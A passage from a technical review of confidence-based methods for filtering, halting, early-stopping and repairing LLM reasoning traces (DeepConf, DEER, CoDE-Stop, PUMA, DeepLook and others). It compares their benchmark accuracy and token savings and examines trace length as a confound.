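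On HMMT 2025, all nine methods of keeping only the top 10% of traces lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy. The worst, which ranked traces by average confidence over the whole trace, lowered it from 92.9% to 80.3%. On BRUMO 2025, eight of the nine methods lowered accuracy, one of them to 82.9%. Only the filter based on the last 2,048 tokens raised it.

Fu and colleagues also compared the best accuracy each method reached with any number of traces up to 512. Keeping the top 10% of traces, ranked by their lowest-confidence window, raised accuracy in 12 of 20 combinations of model and contest and lowered it in the other 8. The changes ranged from −4.7 to +9.4 percentage points and averaged +1.2. Keeping the top 90% made little difference, with an average gain of 0.2 points.

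The gains come from filtering the traces, not from weighting their votes. Without a filter, votes weighted by the lowest window averaged 83.0% over the 23 combinations, the same as plain votes. Althoubi also found no benefit from weighting. Traces have fairly similar scores, so one with a score of 17 gets only slightly more weight than one with 15.

Filtering also needs many traces to start with. A filter that keeps 10% of traces leaves about 51 votes from 512 traces but only 13 from 128. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* reports that, in tests with 128 traces, DeepConf-style scores changed the majority vote only marginally, except when a 10% filter cut the voting set to about 13 traces.

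### Results with halting

In the online form, the gate halts traces while the model is writing them. Fu and colleagues simulated this with finished traces from the same pools, counting each trace's tokens only up to where the gate would have halted it. The table gives accuracy, with the reduction in tokens in brackets.

| Online, budget of 512 traces | Plain vote | Threshold that passes 90% | Threshold that passes 10% |
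|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.1% | 97.0% (56.0%) | 97.9% (84.7%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.8% | 93.0% (32.0%) | 92.0% (76.2%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, BRUMO 2025 | 83.8% | 84.0% (32.6%) | 83.4% (72.8%) |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.8% | 70.0% (23.5%) | 77.6% (64.4%) |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 80.1% | 80.2% (33.7%) | 80.2% (52.9%) |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.5% | 82.8% (28.1%) | 78.1% (52.7%) |

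The largest saving, 84.7% on AIME 2025, came with an accuracy of 97.9% rather than 99.9%. Across the 23 online combinations, the strict threshold raised accuracy in 15, lowered it in 7 and left it unchanged in 1, for an average gain of 1.3 points. That average gain came from the DeepSeek and Qwen models, since gains and losses cancelled out for the two GPT-OSS models.

Differences of about a point are weak evidence. GPT-OSS-120B's plain vote on BRUMO 2025 scored 86.7% in the offline results and 83.8% in the online ones. Fu and colleagues do not explain this 2.9-point gap, which is larger than most of the effects in the second table.

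Much of the token saving comes from the consensus rule, not from halting traces. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-32B's plain vote used 200 million tokens. Halting with the strict threshold cut this to 140 million, and the consensus rule cut it further to 66 million. With the cautious threshold, halting saved only 6 million tokens, and the consensus rule saved another 106 million. The plain vote had no consensus rule, but a developer could easily add one.

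Halting nearly nine in ten traces saved only 30% of the tokens, which implies that the halted traces had on average already run to about two-thirds of a typical trace's length. Halting alone saved more for DeepSeek-8B, between 52% and 57% depending on the question set. The warm-up also limits the savings, because its 16 traces always run to the end. The consensus rule reduced Qwen3-32B's token use by 15% with a budget of 32 traces and by 53% with a budget of 512.

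### Trace length as a rival explanation

Fu and colleagues did not compare their scores with trace length, which requires no extra computation to measure. Mallappa made this comparison in an audit published in October 2026, using 8,000 traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The model produced 16 traces for each of 500 problems, 200 from MATH-500 and 300 from GSM8K.

Mallappa measured AUROC within each problem, so that a score could not rate well just by separating easy problems from hard ones. The analysis excluded traces that hit the 8,192-token limit without an answer, because they would have made length seem a better predictor than it is.

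To remove the effect of length, Mallappa subtracted each problem's average from both the confidence score and the logarithm of the trace length, then fitted a straight line to predict the score from the length. The last row of the table uses only what remains of the score after subtracting the line's prediction.

| Within-problem AUROC | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter traces ranked higher | 0.715 | 0.636 |
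| Lowest 2,048-token window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Lowest window, with length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Ranking by length clearly beat the confidence score on MATH-500 and tied with it on GSM8K. After controlling for length, the confidence score was no better than chance on either set. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, from 0.37 to 0.61 on MATH-500 and from 0.46 to 0.58 on GSM8K, so a small signal may remain.

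Shorter windows did not fix the score. The best alternative on MATH-500, a moving average that gives more weight to recent tokens, reached 0.684, which was still below the result for length. On GSM8K, no alternative beat the 2,048-token window. Only fast fluctuations in confidence carried a little information independent of length. Confidence varied slightly more from one token to the next in incorrect traces, and a score based on this variation kept an AUROC of about 0.55 after length was controlled for. Combining that score with length did not improve the ranking.

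Length predicts correctness in other studies too. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, found it about as useful as stated confidence, but the two were complementary, so confidence may still add information. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) describes a hard contest problem on which a Qwen3 model's incorrect traces averaged 42,500 tokens and its correct ones 35,300. But length is a poor basis for a fixed threshold. Althoubi found that it predicted correctness well on MATH-500, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.93 across eight models, but that its AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.22 on other kinds of tasks, more than that of any other signal in the study.

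Confidence also detects little when the traces being compared are the same length. Bi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning*, paused 64 traces per question after 2,048 tokens and kept the 8 with the best scores. When the score was raw confidence, the kept traces were on average 0.8 points more accurate than all 64, over 20 combinations of model and question set. For GPT-OSS-20B on HMMT 2025, they were less accurate, at 46.3% compared with 48.1%. When the scores came from a small trained module that read the model's internal states, the average gain was 5.2 points. The start of a trace may be a bad place to measure confidence. In Fu and colleagues' offline tests, a filter based on confidence in the first 10% of tokens did worse than the plain vote.

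### Why the lowest window falls as a trace grows

A longer trace tends to have a lower minimum confidence, even if its reasoning is no worse, because it has more points where confidence could be low. Similarly, the coldest week in ten years is usually colder than the coldest week in a single year, even in an unchanged climate.

Averaging over 2,048 tokens would almost remove this effect if each token's confidence varied independently. The average of $w$ independent values has a standard deviation $\sqrt{w}$ times smaller than that of a single value, and $\sqrt{2048}$ is about 45. If single-token confidence had a standard deviation of 4.5, the window averages would have one of 0.1, and the lowest of them would stay close to the mean.

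But Mallappa found that most of the variation in token confidence is in slow rises and falls, which can last longer than the averaging window. Averaging smooths out fast changes but not these slow ones, so the longer a trace runs, the more likely its average is to fall to a new low.

Mallappa checked this within single traces, so that differences between traces could not affect the result. As the examined part of a MATH-500 trace grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, confidence in its lowest window fell by 0.74. Shuffling the tokens' confidence values, which keeps the values but destroys the drift, reduced the fall to 0.15. In an artificial signal with the same amount of drift but random timing, the lowest window fell by 1.10, so drift alone is enough to explain the whole fall.

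The same pattern appears among correct MATH-500 traces alone. Their length had a rank correlation of −0.50 with the confidence of their lowest window, but only −0.08 with their average confidence. Longer correct traces tended to have a lower minimum, though their average confidence was hardly lower. A gate that halts a trace at its first low-confidence window therefore acts partly as a limit on length, and is most likely to trigger falsely on long correct solutions.

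### Hesitation as a false trigger

Fu and colleagues justify using the lowest-confidence window partly by arguing that a run of low-confidence words, such as "wait" and "however", disrupts the reasoning and leads to errors. But the dips at such words look the same in correct and incorrect traces. In Mallappa's audit, confidence at these words fell on average to 1.3 standard deviations below the trace's mean on MATH-500 and 1.0 below it on GSM8K.

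A single dip in confidence barely changes an average over 2,048 tokens, but many dips close together lower it. At the rates Mallappa measured on MATH-500, a typical window contains about 14 hesitation words in an incorrect trace and about 12 in a correct one, too small a difference for a threshold to separate the two. A correct trace with several arithmetic checks in a row can easily contain more hesitation words than an incorrect trace with no checks.

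A model often writes "Wait" when it is about to re-examine a step, so a gate falsely triggered by that word may halt the trace just before the model confirms a correct result or fixes a wrong one.

### Sampling fewer traces instead

Halting traces is only useful if it works better than a simpler way of saving tokens, which is to sample fewer traces and let them all finish. Sampling fewer traces avoids using tokens on traces that are halted before they can contribute a vote.

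Mallappa simulated both on the finished traces. For each problem, 4 traces served as the warm-up, and a gate monitored the other 12. Mallappa tried many thresholds and kept the best accuracy at each level of compute, which favours the gates. On MATH-500, sampling fewer traces was the most accurate option at every level. With half the compute of the full vote, it scored 90.0%, and the best gate scored 88.4%. With 70% of the compute, it scored 90.8%, compared with 88.7% for DeepConf's 2,048-token window and 89.4% for a standard statistical test for a lasting drop. On GSM8K, all the methods were within 0.6 points of each other, or about two problems in 300.

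Halting every trace at a fixed number of tokens did far worse than either approach, because it removed long traces that would have added correct votes. Length still works well for ranking traces within a problem.

The evidence from larger models is more favourable to halting. Fu and colleagues plotted accuracy against tokens for plain votes of different sizes. In 12 of 20 combinations of model and contest, DeepConf with the strict threshold matched the plain vote's accuracy with fewer tokens. With DeepSeek-8B, it used 63% fewer tokens on average at equal accuracy. These savings come partly from the consensus rule, so they overstate the benefit of halting itself.

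Other simple changes can also improve accuracy more than confidence filtering. Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, tested the offline form of DeepConf on GSM8K with a very small model and 8 traces per problem. DeepConf raised the vote's accuracy from 31.6% to 33.4%, while less random sampling without a filter raised it to 41.3%.

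### What a test on large models would need

Mallappa tested one small model on fairly easy problems, so the audit doesn't show that DeepConf fails in the conditions it was designed for. Of the answered traces, 44% on MATH-500 and 75% on GSM8K were shorter than 2,048 tokens. A trace that short has only one window, so its lowest window confidence is just its average confidence. Traces averaged 3,761 tokens on MATH-500 and 2,081 on GSM8K, while Fu and colleagues' token counts imply an average of about 21,000 for GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025.

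The audit also left little room for a filter to help. On MATH-500, the plain vote solved 184 of the 200 problems, and only one of the others had any correct answers among its 16 traces. Only 31 problems had both correct and incorrect answers, which is why the confidence intervals are so wide. GSM8K left more room, since the vote was right on 91% of problems and at least one trace was right on 98%, but no filter helped consistently there either.

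A fair test would use large models on problems hard enough to produce traces many times longer than the window. Mallappa recommends that such studies report trace length as a baseline, along with the AUROC that remains after controlling for length. Fu and colleagues' pools of 4,096 finished traces per problem would be enough for both measurements. They would also show how many of the halted traces were correct, which gives the rate of false triggers.

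The test should also compare halting with a plain vote that uses the same number of tokens and the same consensus rule. Unless both methods use that rule, nobody can tell how much of the reduction in tokens comes from confidence. The researchers would have to choose the score and threshold in advance and use several hundred problems. Repeating a 30-problem contest 64 times averages out random variation in sampling, but one unusual problem can still move the result by more than three percentage points.

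## Answering early when the model seems sure, and giving up when it wavers

With only one trace, there is no vote to supply an answer, so a gate usually stops the reasoning and takes an answer instead of discarding the trace. This could save many tokens. Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, found that five reasoning models generated 41–52% of their reasoning tokens after reaching their final answer. But a gate has to detect when the model has reached its final answer without access to the rest of the trace.

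### Stopping on a trial answer

DEER, which Yang, Si and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, is the method that later work most often uses for comparison. It works in four steps:

1. The model reasons until it writes a word such as "Wait", which often marks a change of direction.
2. The system replaces that word with a prompt for the final answer, and the model writes a trial answer.
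3. The system scores the trial answer by its average highest token probability, as described earlier.
4. If the average is above a threshold, the system ends the reasoning and the model writes its conclusion. Otherwise, the system removes the trial answer and the model continues reasoning.

If a trial answer is three tokens long and the highest probabilities at those positions are 0.99, 0.97 and 0.92, its confidence is 0.96. A gate set at 0.95 would stop the reasoning there.

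Yang and colleagues first checked whether a model could stop reasoning early and still answer correctly. They cut a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's reasoning traces on AIME 2024 at various points and made the model answer immediately. On about 75% of the problems, at least one early cut gave the right answer, and on 37% a cut in the first half did. The model solved a few problems only when its reasoning was cut short.

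On four DeepSeek models, DEER shortened the output by 30–43% and raised average accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 percentage points. The accuracy gains may come partly from a weak baseline. In the original evaluation, the 7-billion-parameter model with full reasoning solved 26.7% of AIME 2024 and wrote fewer than 3,800 tokens per problem, while Min and colleagues got 50.0% from the same model. If a length limit cut off many of the original full traces, DEER gained partly by making the model answer before reaching it. In Min and colleagues' tests, DEER cut that model's token use by 21.5% and did not change its average accuracy across five problem sets.

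DEER can accept a confident wrong answer, since a model that settles on a mistake can pass the confidence threshold as easily as one that has solved the problem. *When Is Thinking Enough?* notes that for the overconfident Qwen3 models, DEER also requires the model to end its reasoning by itself after the trial answer.

The second fault is that DEER never stops a trace in which the model stays unsure. Such a trace runs until the model finishes or reaches its token limit, and these traces use many tokens. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2026) found that correct traces on AIME problems averaged 12,000 tokens and wrong ones more than 25,000. Qwen3-4B got about 31% of these problems wrong, so the wrong traces used nearly half of all its tokens.

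### Adding a rule for giving up

CoDE-Stop, a method from Hosseini and colleagues, keeps DEER's trial answers and adds a second reason to stop. Low confidence at one step is ambiguous because the model may be exploring an idea that will work, so the method adds up signs of trouble over the whole trace.

Let $c_i$ be the confidence of the trial answer at step $i$. The first rule stops the trace at step $k$ if $c_k$ is at least

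$$r_k = \min\left(0.95,\; 0.90 + \frac{0.05}{2}\,k\right).$$

With the settings Hosseini and colleagues chose, the threshold rises only slightly, from 0.925 at the first step to 0.95 at every later step, although they describe it as a rising threshold.

The second rule uses an instability indicator, $v_i$, which is 1 if

$$2c_i - c_{i-1} < 0.55$$

and 0 otherwise. The left side is the confidence that the next step would have if the latest change repeated itself. A step therefore counts as unstable if confidence is low and not recovering, or if it has just fallen sharply.

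The indicators add up to a degeneration score:

$$D_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i v_i, \qquad w_i = 1 + \log\frac{T_k}{T_i},$$

where $T_i$ is the number of tokens written by step $i$. The newest step has a weight of 1, and earlier steps have larger weights. The gate stops the trace when $D_k$ reaches a threshold, $\tau$.

Suppose steps are 1,000 tokens apart, $\tau$ is 3.5, and six trial answers have the confidence values below. The first step has no predecessor, so we do not count it.

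| Step | Confidence | $2c_i - c_{i-1}$ | Unstable? | Score so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | – | – | 0 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.90 | No | 0 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.40 | Yes | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.35 | Yes | 2.29 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.75 | No | 2.73 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Yes | 4.10 |

Step 3 counts as unstable because confidence fell from 0.70 at the previous step, even though its confidence is exactly 0.55. Step 5 is stable, but the score still rises because the weights of steps 3 and 4 grow as the trace gets longer. At step 6 those weights are 1.69 and 1.41, and the new unstable step adds 1, which takes the score past 3.5, so the gate stops the trace. DEER would not have stopped it, because confidence never came near 0.95.

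CoDE-Stop prompts the model for a final answer even when it gives up on a trace, which can rescue useful work. On one AIME problem, discarding the trace would have lost a correct answer. The task was to find the largest four-digit number that becomes divisible by 7 whenever one of its digits is changed to 1. The model found the answer, 5694, and then rechecked it until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, writing "let me check if there" 239 times.

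CoDE-Stop gives early steps larger weights because average confidence rose over time even on wrong traces. The gap between right and wrong traces was therefore clearer early on, and low confidence late in a trace was a poor warning. Yu and colleagues found the opposite for most of a trace, but they measured the probability of the answer the model eventually gave, whereas CoDE-Stop has to use whatever answer the model favours at the time.

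### What CoDE-Stop saves, and how much of it is length

Hosseini and colleagues report using 25–50% fewer tokens than full reasoning, a range that matches the savings in reasoning tokens alone. When the trial answers are also counted, the savings are 19–43%. The table gives average accuracy over four sets of mathematics and science problems, with the total tokens saved in brackets.

| Model | Full reasoning | DEER | CoDE-Stop |
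|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 78.4% | 77.4% (25%) | 76.9% (29%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.3% | 79.6% (38%) | 78.1% (43%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 66.0% | 64.2% (16%) | 63.3% (22%) |
| Nemotron-8B | 73.2% | 72.0% (16%) | 71.3% (19%) |

On every model, CoDE-Stop saved more tokens than DEER but was less accurate. Lowering DEER's threshold would have a similar effect, so these averages alone don't show that the second rule is an improvement. The largest loss was on graduate-level science questions, where Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 65.2% to 54.2%.

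A better test is to compare CoDE-Stop with a simple limit on length. Hosseini and colleagues added such a limit to DEER, stopping any trace after 40 steps. This shortened wrong traces compared with DEER alone, and CoDE-Stop shortened them further at the same accuracy. Using confidence therefore seems to help beyond what a length limit does, although they report only one step limit, and a better-chosen one might have narrowed the gap.

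The savings still depend heavily on trace length. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1, so that a long trace could no longer build up a high score just by being long, almost eliminated the savings. This agrees with Mallappa's audit of windowed token confidence, in which length explained most of the signal.

If a fraction $p$ of the steps is unstable and the steps are equally long, the score after $K$ steps is roughly $2pK$, so a longer trace scores higher even if the same fraction of its steps is unstable. Hosseini and colleagues therefore set the threshold $\tau$ in proportion to the average number of steps on each set of problems. For Qwen3-4B on AIME, $\tau$ is 5.3 and the average trace has 14.4 steps. A trace of that length reaches the threshold if about 18% of its steps are unstable, while a trace twice as long would reach it at about 9%.

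### Asking the model whether it has thought enough

A gate can use the model's stated confidence instead of token probabilities. Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *Think Just Enough*, pause the model at each "Wait" and have it choose one of ten labels, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". They ask it to consider both whether it has explored the problem enough and whether its reasoning seems right. If it chooses "Almost certain", the system ends the reasoning. If the model tries to finish with a lower label, the system makes it continue a little longer.

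They tested three models with 32 billion parameters on four sets of mathematics problems and one of science questions. The table gives average accuracy, with the reduction in length in brackets.

| Model | Full reasoning | DEER | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 76.8% | 77.5% (19%) | 79.2% (19%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.3% | 78.8% (31%) | 81.3% (19%) |
| R1-Distill-32B | 66.8% | 68.2% (18%) | 67.4% (24%) |

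Stopping on stated confidence did not lower average accuracy on any of the models. The apparent gains in accuracy are weak evidence, because most of QwQ's improvement comes from solving three more of the 30 problems on AIME 2024. But the savings are much better than in Lewis-Lim and colleagues' tests, where stated confidence was nearly useless for deciding whether to reason at all. The models in those tests rated answers they had given without reasoning, whereas these models rated work in progress.

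The labels leave little room to adjust the threshold. On AIME 2024, lowering QwQ's threshold by one label, to "Highly likely", reduced accuracy from 76.7% to 70.0% and saved only another 3% of tokens. Lowering it by one more label changed little, because the model rarely used the lower labels. When Kim and colleagues tried the method on a 7-billion-parameter model not specially trained to reason, accuracy dropped much more.

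### Stopping on average entropy

In *Think Just Enough*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) let a model reason in up to four passes of at most 8,192 tokens each. After the first pass, the system averages the entropy of the next-token distribution over all the tokens. It stops if the result is no higher than the average for correct answers in a calibration set, which can be as small as five to ten examples.

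The paper reports token savings of 27–50% for three models, with no loss of accuracy in its main results, but both figures need qualifying. When a question stopped early, Sharma and Chopra still scored the answer the model gave after all four passes, so stopping could not lower the score. One of their later tests suggests that stopping early did reduce accuracy. For GPT-OSS-20B on graduate science questions, 94% of the answers to the stopped questions were correct after four passes, but only about 80% were correct after the first. The gate stopped 38% of the questions, so the overall loss could be around five percentage points.

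The reported savings also look too high. On the two contests with 30 problems, every saving in the main results is a multiple of 1/30, such as 36.7% (11 of 30), which suggests that the figures are the share of questions stopped early. A stopped question still uses the first of the four passes, so if the passes were equally long, the true savings would be about a quarter smaller.

Average entropy differed between right and wrong answers on these models. For GPT-OSS-120B on the science questions, it was 0.58 bits for right answers and 0.73 for wrong ones. For Llama 3.3 70B, an older model without the same reasoning training, the averages were 0.24 and 0.26, which was not a statistically significant difference. A developer would have to measure the difference on the intended model before using this signal.

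### Training confidence without a stopping rule

*Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop* (Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues, September 2026) describes a method that shortens reasoning without any gate at run time. The researchers have a model solve competition problems, 600 in total, pause it at various points where it writes "Wait", and measure the probability it assigns to a trial answer. They then train the model to predict that probability as a percentage from the reasoning so far. The training does not reward short traces or use the correct answers. After each round, the model writes new traces for the next one.

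The trained models reason as usual, without stating their confidence, but write less. On five sets of mathematics, science and coding problems, Qwen3-4B used 19% fewer tokens, and three other models used 10–11% fewer. Average accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +1.1 percentage points, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

It is unclear why predicting confidence shortens reasoning, but the confidence values used as labels matter. When the researchers shuffled these values among the training examples, one model's token use didn't change and the other's rose by 4%. With the correct values, token use fell by 12% and 10% in the same comparison. Because the labels come from the model's own probabilities, the training can't correct a model that is confidently wrong.

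*ConCISE* (Qiao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses confidence more directly in training. It ends the reasoning in the training examples once a short probe shows that the model is confident, then trains the model on the shortened traces. This roughly halved response length with one training method, but the training explicitly teaches the model to write less.

### Counting premature stops

A drop in average accuracy does not show how often a gate stopped the reasoning too soon. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly with full reasoning and 770 with the gate. The gate may have stopped too soon on 30 questions, or it may have stopped too soon on 80 and kept 50 correct answers that further reasoning would have changed to wrong ones.

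Developers can separate these cases by letting every trace finish and comparing the answer at the stopping point with the final one. Min and colleagues call a stop premature if its answer is wrong and full reasoning would have corrected it. By this definition, 42.4% of the failures of confidence-based stopping were premature. The other failures would have been wrong anyway, so stopping early didn't reduce accuracy there.

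The paper on training confidence puts the same comparison into a formula:

$$U_t = \mathbf{1}[\text{final answer is right}] - \mathbf{1}[\text{trial answer at } t \text{ is right}].$$

$U_t$ is 1 when further reasoning would correct a wrong answer, −1 when it would make a correct answer wrong, and 0 when it would not change whether the answer is correct. The average $U_t$ over the traces that a gate stops is the accuracy lost by stopping them. On one model's AIME traces, average $U_t$ was highest when confidence was low and close to zero when it was high.

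Chance affects these comparisons, because a model may give different answers from the same partial trace. In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) therefore sampled eight answers at each of many random stopping points. Accuracy generally improved with more reasoning, but right answers turned into wrong ones more often than chance would explain. Chance therefore doesn't account for all the right answers that a gate saves by stopping early.

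### Counting the trial answers

Trial answers use tokens too, and the number varies widely between implementations. With Nemotron-8B on graduate science questions, Min and colleagues found that DEER used more than four times as many tokens as full reasoning. In Hosseini and colleagues' CoDE-Stop tests, with the same model and questions, DEER used 18% fewer tokens than full reasoning, and the trial answers added only 84 tokens per trace. The most likely explanation is that the two sets of tests allowed trial answers of different lengths.

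Min and colleagues' own method, PUMA, reduces this overhead by asking for fewer trial answers. A small model compares each reasoning step with the one before it, and PUMA requests a trial answer only when the new step seems to repeat earlier reasoning. It normally ends the reasoning when two trial answers in a row agree, the first has a confidence above 98%, and the second's confidence is not much lower. Across five models, PUMA used 26% fewer tokens on average, counting the trial answers, with no loss in average accuracy. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) points out that PUMA's stopping rule has no statistical bound on its error rate.

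In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published an audit of ten stopping methods that includes this overhead. They recorded one full reasoning trace for each question and replayed that same trace for every method. The table gives average accuracy on mathematics and science.

| Model | Full reasoning | DEER | PUMA | CoDE-Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 82.4% | 77.3% | 79.9% | 60.1% |
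| Gemma 4 E4B | 59.0% | 57.3% | 56.4% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 80.2% | 68.6% | 65.1% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.1% | 74.0% | 78.4% | 59.0% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 74.9% | 71.5% | 72.0% | 50.4% |

All three methods lost accuracy on every model, and CoDE-Stop lost more than 20 points on four of the five. Stopping too early was the main cause of failure for most of the methods in the audit. CoDE-Stop's losses were far larger than in its original tests, which may be partly due to its settings. Nguyen and colleagues used default settings for methods that need no training, but the original values of $\tau$ ranged from 0.9 to 90.7 depending on the model and the problems, so the method needs new thresholds for each use.

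A model may also keep reasoning after it is forced to stop. When the gate stopped Qwen3.5-4B early in a trace, the model seemed to continue reasoning inside its answer nearly half the time, while GPT-OSS-20B almost never did. These rates are approximate because the test looked for words such as "wait" and "hmm", but any reasoning that continues in the answer reduces the savings.

Trial answers work worst for code. A program usually begins with standard imports and a function declaration, which a model can predict confidently before it has worked out the solution. A short trial answer may contain nothing else. This may be why, in Hosseini and colleagues' tests of confidence training, DEER cut Nemotron-8B's tokens on a set of programming problems by 85% and its accuracy from 44.2% to 17.4%. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed longer trial answers for code, DEER lost at most 8.5 percentage points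 of accuracy on any model. But each check requires more computation when the trial answer is longer, and on four of the five models DEER achieved little of the possible saving.

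## Patching or restarting a doubtful branch

When confidence drops, a system can try to repair the reasoning instead of halting it or taking the current answer. It can ask the model to review what it has written and then continue. It can delete the latest part, perhaps only a sentence, and have the model rewrite it. Or it can generate several continuations from the same point and keep the best. All of these use extra tokens, and a false trigger can lead the system to change correct work.

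### Discarding, rewriting and reviewing compared

In *Reflective Confidence*, Zeng, Yang and Wang (2025) tried three responses to the same trigger, using Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025. For each problem, the system uses 16 warm-up traces and monitors 16 more. The trigger works like DeepConf's, with the cautious threshold that about 90% of the warm-up traces would pass.

One version discards the trace. Another deletes the last sentence and lets the model try again from there. The version the paper is named after shows the model the problem and its partial solution, and asks it to find and correct any errors. It then adds this review to the trace and lets the model continue.

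| Response to low confidence | Accuracy | Problems solved, of 30 | Interrupted traces that ended correct | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the trace | 73.3% | 22 | – | 15.6 million |
| Rewrite the last sentence | 76.7% | 23 | 35.4% | 16.5 million |
| Review and continue | 83.3% | 25 | 65.8% | 18.0 million |

Reviewing traces solved three more problems than discarding them. Even if reviewing lost none of the problems that discarding solved, this is weak evidence, since three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time. At the threshold used, the gate should interrupt only about 2 of the 16 monitored traces on a typical problem. Reviewing two traces can change the result only when the vote is close, so some of the gap may come from ordinary differences between runs.

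The baseline also looks low. A plain vote over 32 traces scored 70.0% here, while Fu and colleagues got 82.5% from 512 traces of the same model on the same contest.

Anyone who implements the method will also need to add the minus sign missing from its formula for token confidence. The omission is probably a misprint, because Zeng and colleagues write that higher values mean greater confidence. Without the minus sign, the two earlier examples would score −3.1 and −1.1 instead of 3.1 and 1.1. The more certain prediction would get the lower score, and the gate would interrupt the model where it was most certain.

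### Why the share ending correct can mislead

Zeng and colleagues call the share of interrupted traces that end correct the "salvage rate". But some of those traces would have ended correct without any help. Let $b$ be the share that would have been right if left alone, $r$ the chance that a review rescues a wrong trace, and $g$ the chance that it spoils a right one. Then

$$\text{share ending correct} = b(1-g) + (1-b)\,r.$$

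If $b = 0.4$, $g = 0.1$ and $r = 0.5$, reviewing raises the share by 26 percentage points, to 66%. If $b = 0.7$, $g = 0.15$ and $r = 0.2$, reviewing lowers the share by more than 4 points, also to about 66%.

Measuring $b$ requires letting a copy of each interrupted trace continue unchanged, which Zeng and colleagues did not do. Their rewriting version comes closest, because it keeps all but one sentence, so its traces should succeed about as often as untouched ones. If they do, $b$ is around 35% and reviewing added about 30 percentage points, which would mean that it did repair some traces. The estimate is rough because each version probably interrupted fewer than 60 traces, and not necessarily the same ones.

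A review can also leave an error in place while appearing to fix it. In the paper's example, the model has to place white and black chips on a five-by-five grid so that each row and column contains only one colour and no further chip fits. Its confidence falls while it is checking whether some rows could stay empty. In the review, it concludes that every row and column must have a colour, then starts counting all the ways of colouring them. That count is 2⁵ × 2⁵ = 1,024, but the right answer is 902 because some colourings leave room for more chips. If all the rows are white, for instance, a black column stays empty and more white chips fit there. The example stops before the final answer, so the model may still have noticed the error.

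### How far back to go

Rewriting one sentence does little good if the mistake came much earlier, because the new sentence still builds on it. *Re²* (2026) compares continuing from part of a wrong trace with solving the problem from scratch, and concludes that final accuracy depends heavily on the quality of the early reasoning. It trains models to start again when an attempt looks unpromising.

Restarting can stop a model from repeating a wrong answer without leading it to the right one. *AhaPro* (2026) tested this on picture puzzles with two Qwen models, removing each model's earlier reasoning but keeping the evidence that conflicted with its answer. The models stuck to their wrong answers less often, by 32 and 39 percentage points, but found the right answer only slightly more often. They also made more errors on puzzles where their earlier answer had been correct.

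*When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (Hasan, Jain and Samin, 2026) gives a method for choosing between continuing and restarting, based on how much each adds to the overall chance of success. Let $s(k)$ be the probability that one attempt solves a problem within $k$ blocks of computation. After $k$ blocks, continuing for $h$ more adds $s(k+h) - s(k)$, while starting again for $h$ blocks adds $(1 - s(k))\,s(h)$.

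Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time in one block and 60% of the time in two. If the first block fails, continuing succeeds 43% of the time (0.30 / 0.70), while restarting succeeds 30% of the time. If the two-block figure were 51%, continuing would also succeed 30% of the time, because the first block would have left nothing useful to build on.

They measured this on 57 olympiad proof problems, with blocks of 200,000 tokens. When GPT-5.5 received a sketch of a working strategy in at most 25 words, it finished the proof within one block in 162 of 171 attempts. Its main difficulty was finding the idea, and a fresh attempt is about as likely to find it as more time on an old one. Claude Opus 4.8 benefited more from extra computation after it had a strategy, which favours continuing. These choices used no confidence score, so they also provide a baseline for a confidence gate. A restart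 triggered by low confidence should do better than a fixed rule for that model.

### Branching where confidence drops

In *DeepLook*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) generate many continuations at doubtful points and leave the rest of the trace alone. Their method has six stages:

1. The model writes a segment of 512 tokens, and the system averages its token confidence.
2. The gate triggers if the average is at or below the 10th percentile of the latest eight segments.
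3. The system deletes the segment and generates 64 replacements of the same length. It extends each by another 512 tokens to see where it leads.
4. It ranks the replacements by the average confidence of these extensions, then throws the extensions away.
5. The best replacement normally joins the main trace, which the gate continues to monitor. The system finishes the other leading branches without further checks, keeping between 6 and 16 in all. It keeps more when confidence has dropped further.
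6. After at most two rounds of branching, all the finished traces vote.

The latest segment is one of the eight, so the gate triggers whenever that segment is the least confident of them. If confidence fluctuated at random, about one segment in eight would trigger it. A long trace will therefore almost always trigger the gate at least once, even if the model is confident throughout. The trigger needs no warm-up traces and adapts to each model, but while it finds the weak points of a trace, it doesn't show whether the trace as a whole is bad.

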